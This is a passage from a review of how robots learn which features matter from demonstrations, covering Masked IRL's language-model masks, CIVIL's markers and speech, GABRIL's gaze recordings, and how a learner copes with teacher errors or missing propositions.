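The program adds this penalty, multiplied by a constant, to the usual training error. The reward can still depend on a number that the mask wrongly marks as irrelevant, if the demonstrations support doing so strongly enough. Setting the masked numbers to zero would remove that possibility. In the experiments, that method worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks. Deleting a proposition from a formula learner's list would likewise prevent the learner from ever using it. Lowering the prior probability of clauses that mention the proposition would be gentler, because the learner could still use it given strong enough evidence.

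Masked IRL performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language and demonstrations, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot, the gap between the behaviour chosen with its rewards and the best available behaviour was 45% smaller than with an earlier method, and 59% smaller when the masks were perfect.

People often leave out the important word. If the instruction is just "Stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path. If the robot swerved around the table, the model can expand the instruction to "Stay away from the table". Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The quality of the masks depended on the instruction:

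| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by the model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the facts the model marked as relevant were irrelevant, which leaves some spurious correlations in place. With vague instructions, the masks also hid about a tenth of the relevant facts, and clarification did not reduce that share.

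Clarification cannot separate facts that coincide in the demonstrations. If the laptop is always next to the person, a path that avoids one also avoids the other. The model is told to return every plausible reading in such cases, but it returned only 1.12 readings on average. The tests of vague instructions involved just one relevant object at a time.

A teacher's words can also be ambiguous. A teacher who says "take the red mug to the sink" may require a red mug, or may mention the colour only to show which object they mean. A language model can predict from general knowledge that colour rarely matters when someone wants a mug, but this prediction will be wrong in a household where the red mug belongs to a guest.

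### Marking objects and following the teacher's gaze

Teachers can also point to what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup is always beside a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for a place next to the bowl instead of reaching for the cup.

They show why more demonstrations of this kind don't help a linear policy, which multiplies its inputs X by weights W to get an action. If the inputs are correlated, there are nonzero weights V for which XV = 0, so W and W + V produce the same actions on those inputs. For example, if the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup, "go to the cup", "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" and the average of the two all give the same position. If the bowl is then moved 30 cm, the second rule misses the cup by 30 cm and the average misses it by 15 cm.

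In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small markers on the relevant objects before the demonstration and names objects aloud during it. The program blacks out everything else in the images and trains a policy on what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions afterwards.

Ten people, eight of whom had worked with robots before, taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with CIVIL, which uses markers and speech, and five minutes to teach without them. Using the markers and speech reduced the average number of demonstrations from about 11 to 9. The robot succeeded in over 77% of tests with CIVIL, compared with about 40% for plain behavioural cloning. The markers also gave the program exact positions, which probably helped with grasping, so the difference does not show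 how much of the improvement came from resolving confusion about which facts mattered.

Dai and colleagues point out that a teacher may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. If the teacher marks the cup but not the coffee machine, the policy trains on images that don't show the machine.

Recording the teacher's gaze requires less effort from the teacher. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded experts' gaze while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. They trained a network to predict the expert's actions and to concentrate its activity on the parts of the image where the expert had looked. The agent doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

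In Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, the average score was 27.1% higher than with plain cloning. The best earlier method in the comparison gained 17.9%. In the driving simulator, the improvement was about 8%, both on familiar routes and in new weather and light. The researchers also tried using gaze recordings for a fifth of the data in two games, and the results were reasonable.

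The method assumes that the expert doesn't look at misleading features. That is plausible for a symbol in the corner of a game screen, which players have no reason to look at, but less plausible on a real road, and the researchers discarded recordings in which the expert became distracted. They also say that the method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

Markers and gaze identify places in an image, so they can separate a cup from a bowl but not *mug* from *red*, because both are properties of the object the teacher is looking at. The teacher has to answer a question or use words to separate those properties.

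### Wrong answers and missing propositions

Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher always judges runs correctly. If a program discards every formula that contradicts an answer, one wrong answer can permanently remove the right formula. With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten questions is 40%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to 7%, provided the errors are independent. Repeating questions doesn't help if the teacher has misunderstood what the robot is showing.

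A correct answer can also mislead the learner if it depends on a fact that the list of propositions leaves out. Suppose the teacher wants a clean mug, but there is no proposition for *clean*. The robot asks about a run with a dirty blue mug, and the teacher rejects it. The learner concludes that blue mugs are unacceptable and keeps F red. The other methods have the same weakness. Peng's program can ask only about concepts it can edit, and Janaka expects the explanation to name the relevant propositions.

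Sometimes conflicting verdicts show that a proposition is missing. If the teacher later accepts a run with a clean blue mug, the learner has two identical traces with opposite verdicts, and no formula over its propositions can fit both. The program can show the teacher both runs again. If the teacher changes one verdict, the original was a mistake. If the teacher repeats both, the program should ask how the runs differ, and someone will have to add a proposition for that difference.
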